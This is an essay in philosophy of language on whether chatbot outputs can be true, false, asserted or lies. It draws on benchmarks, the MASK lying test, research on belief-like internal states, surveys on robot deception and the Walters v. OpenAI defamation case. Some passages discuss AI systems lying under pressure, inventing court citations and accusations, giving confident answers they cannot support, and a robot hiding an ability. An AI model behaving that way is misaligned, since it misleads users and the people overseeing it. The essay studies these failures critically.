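When a chatbot writes "I read your essay" about an essay it never received, most users would call the sentence false. Developers make the same judgement about thousands of answers at a time, and call the errors "hallucinations". Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that people who worry about hallucinations assume that some output presents things as facts. False sentences bother us much less when we have asked for a short story. So people usually treat model text as true or false, and also as something like assertion, but a sentence might be false even though nobody asserted it.

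### How a benchmark marks an answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, introduced a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each question has a short reference answer. A separate language model compares a model's answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall score is

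100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 20 would score 20. If it guessed at those 20 and got them all wrong, it would score 0.

Suppose a model is asked where Peano taught and answers "Bologna", when the reference answer is "Turin". Everyone in the dispute can agree that the answer should lose a point, but they have to explain why in different ways. If words get their reference from their history, from the rules of English or from human authors, then "Bologna" names a city, the question supplies the rest of the sentence, and the resulting sentence is false. Cappelen and Dever, who think that chatbots have beliefs, could add that the model is probably mistaken about Peano, though it might only be guessing.

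Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more complicated account, because they hold that the answer has only an ersatz meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. For them, the mark therefore records that such a speaker would have given a false answer. Strawson's followers could similarly say that anyone who used the word to answer the question would have made a false statement.

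None of this would change the scores. The marker is also a language model, which is a little awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because on their view its verdict "incorrect" would mean nothing either. But the marker can usefully sort answers without saying anything about them, as a machine sorts coins, and people can compare its verdicts with their own.

Other benchmarks do depend on whether models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure lying, which requires a speaker to say something they know or believe to be false. It asks the model a neutral question three times and then asks about two related details. If the answers are consistent, it treats them as the model's belief and counts a later statement that contradicts them as a lie. If models have no beliefs, "Bologna" would still be the wrong answer about Peano, and the benchmark would still measure whether answers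 change under pressure, but "lying" would be the wrong word for such a change.

### Belief, commitment and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such models still can't be sanctioned.

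According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning requires that listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and that training on human ratings may make a chatbot sensitive to such judgements, but they deny that a chatbot has interests that a loss of credibility could harm. An imaginary thermometer illustrates why harm might be necessary. It has a button for reporting inaccurate readings, and after enough reports it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it would be strange to say that anyone had punished it or that it had been making assertions.

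The thermometer example is a good reason to think that responding to criticism isn't enough for assertion. It is less clear that a speaker must also have something to lose. A dying woman who names her killer has very little to lose by being wrong, but she has surely asserted something. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she still wants people to believe her. In that case a chatbot would need to care about something in order to assert anything, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots do.

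Belief is another possible requirement for assertion. Liars assert things they don't believe, so Williams and Bayne consider the weaker requirement that an asserter must be capable of believing or disbelieving what it says. They think models may partly meet it. In experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, shifting a model's internal activity in a particular direction made it treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made it treat true statements as false. An internal state that affects output in this way functions partly like a belief.

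Commitment is harder to assess. People who assert something are supposed to defend it when someone challenges it, and withdraw it when they can't. Chatbots do this fairly well, as Williams and Bayne note, and they also shift between answering, joking, warning and quoting. But a system might follow norms without being bound by them. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A chatbot that corrects itself when a user objects is responding to a norm. To own the norm, it would have to treat its claim as a commitment that others could hold it accountable for, which Leighton thinks models don't do.

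The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it, so the second half denies what the first half implied. The absurdity disappears if a pupil reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds the rest as a comment, because the pupil isn't asserting that it is raining.

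Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models Moorean sentences about 200 different subjects. When the speaker was reading aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted more of the sentences, by 40 percentage points on average and by 53 points when they reasoned before answering. This setting made much less difference for ordinary sentences and for Moorean sentences that weren't on the worksheet, so the models distinguished asserting from reciting. However, when Zheng and colleagues asked which situations a speaker might be in, the models allowed for speakers who said things the models would not have said in the same situation. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

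### Toddlers, props and proxies

Williams and Bayne think both sides are partly right. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" It is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she may have a poor grasp of what others know and no reputation to protect. Williams and Bayne call such answers "proto-assertions" and argue that chatbots make them too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. For example, a chatbot can explain its reasons far better than a toddler can.

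The comparison also suggests that truth requires less than assertion does. If the toddler did go to the zoo, most people would readily call her answer true, even if they were unsure whether she had asserted it. But the example doesn't show that truth is possible without any intentions, because she presumably wanted to tell somebody about the zoo.

Williams and Bayne reject two other compromises. Fintan Mallory has argued that people who talk to a chatbot are engaged in make-believe, using the chatbot as a prop, as children use a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot would then differ from a pocket calculator only in being a better prop, and the difference seems to be more than one of appearance. The other compromise treats chatbots as proxies for people. Against it, Williams and Bayne borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another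 person's script conveys that person's assertion, but nobody wrote a script for most chatbot replies. A spokesperson with some freedom in what to say makes their own assertions about what their employer thinks, and so must have the abilities that assertion requires. A chatbot treated as a spokesperson would still need those abilities.

Some recent replies offer less of a compromise. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that chatbots only simulate assertion, because their output reflects statistical regularities rather than participation in a practice of making commitments, and proposes calling the results "degenerate speech acts". *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* holds that responsibility for a chatbot's speech would most naturally fall on the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't speak, or we must broaden our idea of responsibility to apply to them.

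These disagreements are mostly about who answers for a claim. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, gives the example of a lawyer called Lee, who filed a brief citing a nonexistent court case, *Matter of Bourguignon*. A chatbot had supplied the citation. Lee was answerable because lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite. The chatbot had no such duty, but anyone could have searched for the case before Lee filed the brief and found that it didn't exist.

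### Why Frege can accept a no and Strawson can't

Frege distinguished the thought a sentence expresses from the force with which it is used, such as assertion. On this distinction, a model's "Peano taught in Turin" could be true even if chatbots assert nothing, as long as it expresses the thought that Peano taught in Turin. The absence of an assertion is no reason to deny that it expresses this thought.

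Strawson, by contrast, held that statements rather than sentences are true or false, and that people make statements by using sentences. If the model makes no statement and nobody else is using the words, there is nothing to be true or false. Someone could later use the output to make a true statement, such as a teacher who copies it into a handout.

The handout example is a problem for this view. Suppose the chatbot wrote "Peano taught in Bologna" and a colleague catches the mistake before the teacher uses the sentence. We would naturally say that the colleague found a false sentence, and it would be odd to say that the sentence would have become false only if the teacher had handed it out. Strawson's followers can answer that the colleague discovered that the teacher would have said something false by using it. This answer works for the Peano sentence, but not for "Smith resigned", because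 different teachers might use that sentence to talk about different Smiths.

A Strawsonian who denies that models assert anything could still hold that models refer, because using a name doesn't always involve asserting something. Someone who says "Suppose Peano taught in Bologna" refers to Peano without claiming anything about where he taught. But the Strawsonian would then need to explain how a model uses words if it doesn't make statements with them.

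### The charge of bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which needs only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that "bullshit" describes its errors better than "hallucination" does.

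"ChatGPT is bullshit" assumes that the output can be false, and calls the errors "falsehoods". The argument needs this assumption because indifference to truth is not enough for bullshit. Ants are indifferent to truth, but if they traced a sentence in the sand, nobody would accuse them of bullshitting. Bullshit must at least look like a claim about how things are, and it can turn out to be true. A salesman who says that a car has had one previous owner, without having checked, may be right. Someone who thinks that model output is meaningless can therefore call it bullshit only as part of a pretence that a competent speaker wrote it.

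Whether models are indifferent to truth depends on how developers train them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes this indifference to training on human ratings, which it says encodes "politeness to persons, indifference to truth-conditions". Its example is a model that says a meeting is at 3 PM without access to anybody's calendar. Raters who prefer definite answers and don't check them would encourage this. But if developers reward a model for correct answers and penalise it only for wrong ones, as the score for AA-Omniscience does, then the truth about Peano affects what the model learns to write. Such a model may not care about anything, but it would be misleading to call it indifferent in the same way as the salesman.

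*The Polite Liar* also calls the sentence about the meeting an assertion that violates the norms of assertion. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the model has not asserted anything. But the sentence may still be false, and the developers may be to blame for it.

### Whether people think a machine can lie

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed the checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks for the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. In half the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had gone out without Ken knowing, so what he said was true by accident.

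| | Said the human lied | Said the robot lied |
|---|---|---|
| Ken's statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| Ken's statement was true | 75% | 64% |

The difference between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant. In every version, about three-quarters or more of the participants said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though when the statement was true, they said this more often of the human than of the robot. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

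These results show that people will readily call a robot's statement a lie, but the story makes this easy. Participants read what Ken knows and thinks, and the robot is described as able to make its own decisions. They might judge differently if they read only that a program had generated the sentence. Kneer also asked whether what Ken said was true or false, but used the question to check that people had understood the story, and excluded those who failed. Kneer therefore assumed that a robot's statement has a truth value and did not test whether people think so. The participants also did not say whether Ken had asserted anything.

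In the version where Ken's statement was true, most people still said he had lied. They were evidently judging whether he meant to mislead the guest, not whether his statement was true. A survey about machine lying therefore doesn't directly measure what people think about machine falsehood.

In a study of 498 people, each participant read about one kind of robot deception. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports that participants disapproved most of a robot hiding an ability it had, and that when they found a deception unacceptable, they tended to blame the robot's developers or owners. Kneer now leads a project on conversations with AI. Its experiments comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and people are still in preparation, according to HERA's *NIHAI*.

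### A proof that nobody had time to read

In one case from mathematics, the meanings are much less open to dispute. The Riemann zeta function, written ζ, takes a complex number and gives another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

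Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. The proof must have contained a great many intermediate statements that no person had read when the community certified it, let alone asserted. It would be hard to explain how those statements supported the theorem if they were neither true nor false, because a proof works by deriving truths from other truths. Strawson's followers could say that anyone who did state them would have spoken truly. They could also point out that Alpöge put the theorem forward, so at least the conclusion had somebody to assert it. (Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", reports computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines, which a person could actually read.)

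People stipulate what Lean's expressions mean, and even Chomsky allows that notation designed for science can refer. But the checking program only checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules. It doesn't use the stipulated meanings, and it would accept the same file if people had decided that the symbols stood for something else. So the program can guarantee that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and definitions, but not that it is the one Riemann conjectured.

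To know what a statement in Lean means, people have to read the definitions, which can be surprising. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines division so that 1/0 = 0. Mathematicians normally say that 1/0 has no value, but it is convenient in Lean for division to give a result for every pair of numbers. A reader who took "1/0 = 0" to be about ordinary division would wrongly conclude that Lean had proved something false. Similarly, the zeta function ordinarily has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis therefore includes the condition that the number is not 1, and a reader has to know about this convention to see that the condition leaves out nothing Riemann was talking about. If somebody had defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean might have accepted a valid proof about a different function.

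Reading the definitions takes far less work than reading the proof, and mathematicians can do it without knowing what Claude intended, if it intended anything. They compare the meaning of the formal statement with the meaning of Riemann's.

Tyler Burge's "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) asks what entitles people to believe a theorem because a computer has proved it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians knew this theorem only as scientists know the result of an experiment. Burge took the opposite view. He had argued earlier that people are entitled to accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, because intelligible messages normally come from a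 rational source. He extended this argument to computers, whose output may be rational because of the people behind the machine.

Burge meant "presented as true" to cover more than assertion, so a reader might still be entitled to accept a chatbot's output even if chatbots assert nothing. But this entitlement depends on understanding what one accepts, so readers of the Lean proof can rely on the theorem only as far as they understand the definitions in it. Contrary evidence also defeats the entitlement. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases has a good reason not to accept a citation without looking it up, whereas the checking program gives mathematicians further reason to accept the proof.

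### Walters v. OpenAI

Courts have had to decide the legal consequences of false model output about a person. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. In ChatGPT's summary, the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found out the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

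In law, a statement can defame someone even if the speaker didn't intend to refer to them. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), an English newspaper said it had invented Artemus Jones, a disreputable churchwarden in one of its articles. A barrister with that name still won damages, because readers who knew him could reasonably take the article to be about him.

In May 2025 the court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output to state actual facts. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned users that the system made mistakes, and Riehl had the real complaint and did not believe the accusation. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, or that it had known the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. As a public figure, Walters had to show such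 knowledge or recklessness. The court also found that he had suffered no damage he could recover for.

When the court ruled that the output did not state facts, it was considering how a reader should take the words, which is closer to what Frege called force than to content. It did not thereby rule that the output was neither true nor false. It had no trouble identifying the accusation against Walters, who sued because it was false. On fault, the court examined what OpenAI had done to prevent errors and warn people about them, and did not need to decide whether ChatGPT had intended or asserted anything. If OpenAI had known about the accusation and kept letting ChatGPT repeat it to readers who believed it, Walters would have had a much stronger case, but the words would have meant the same thing.
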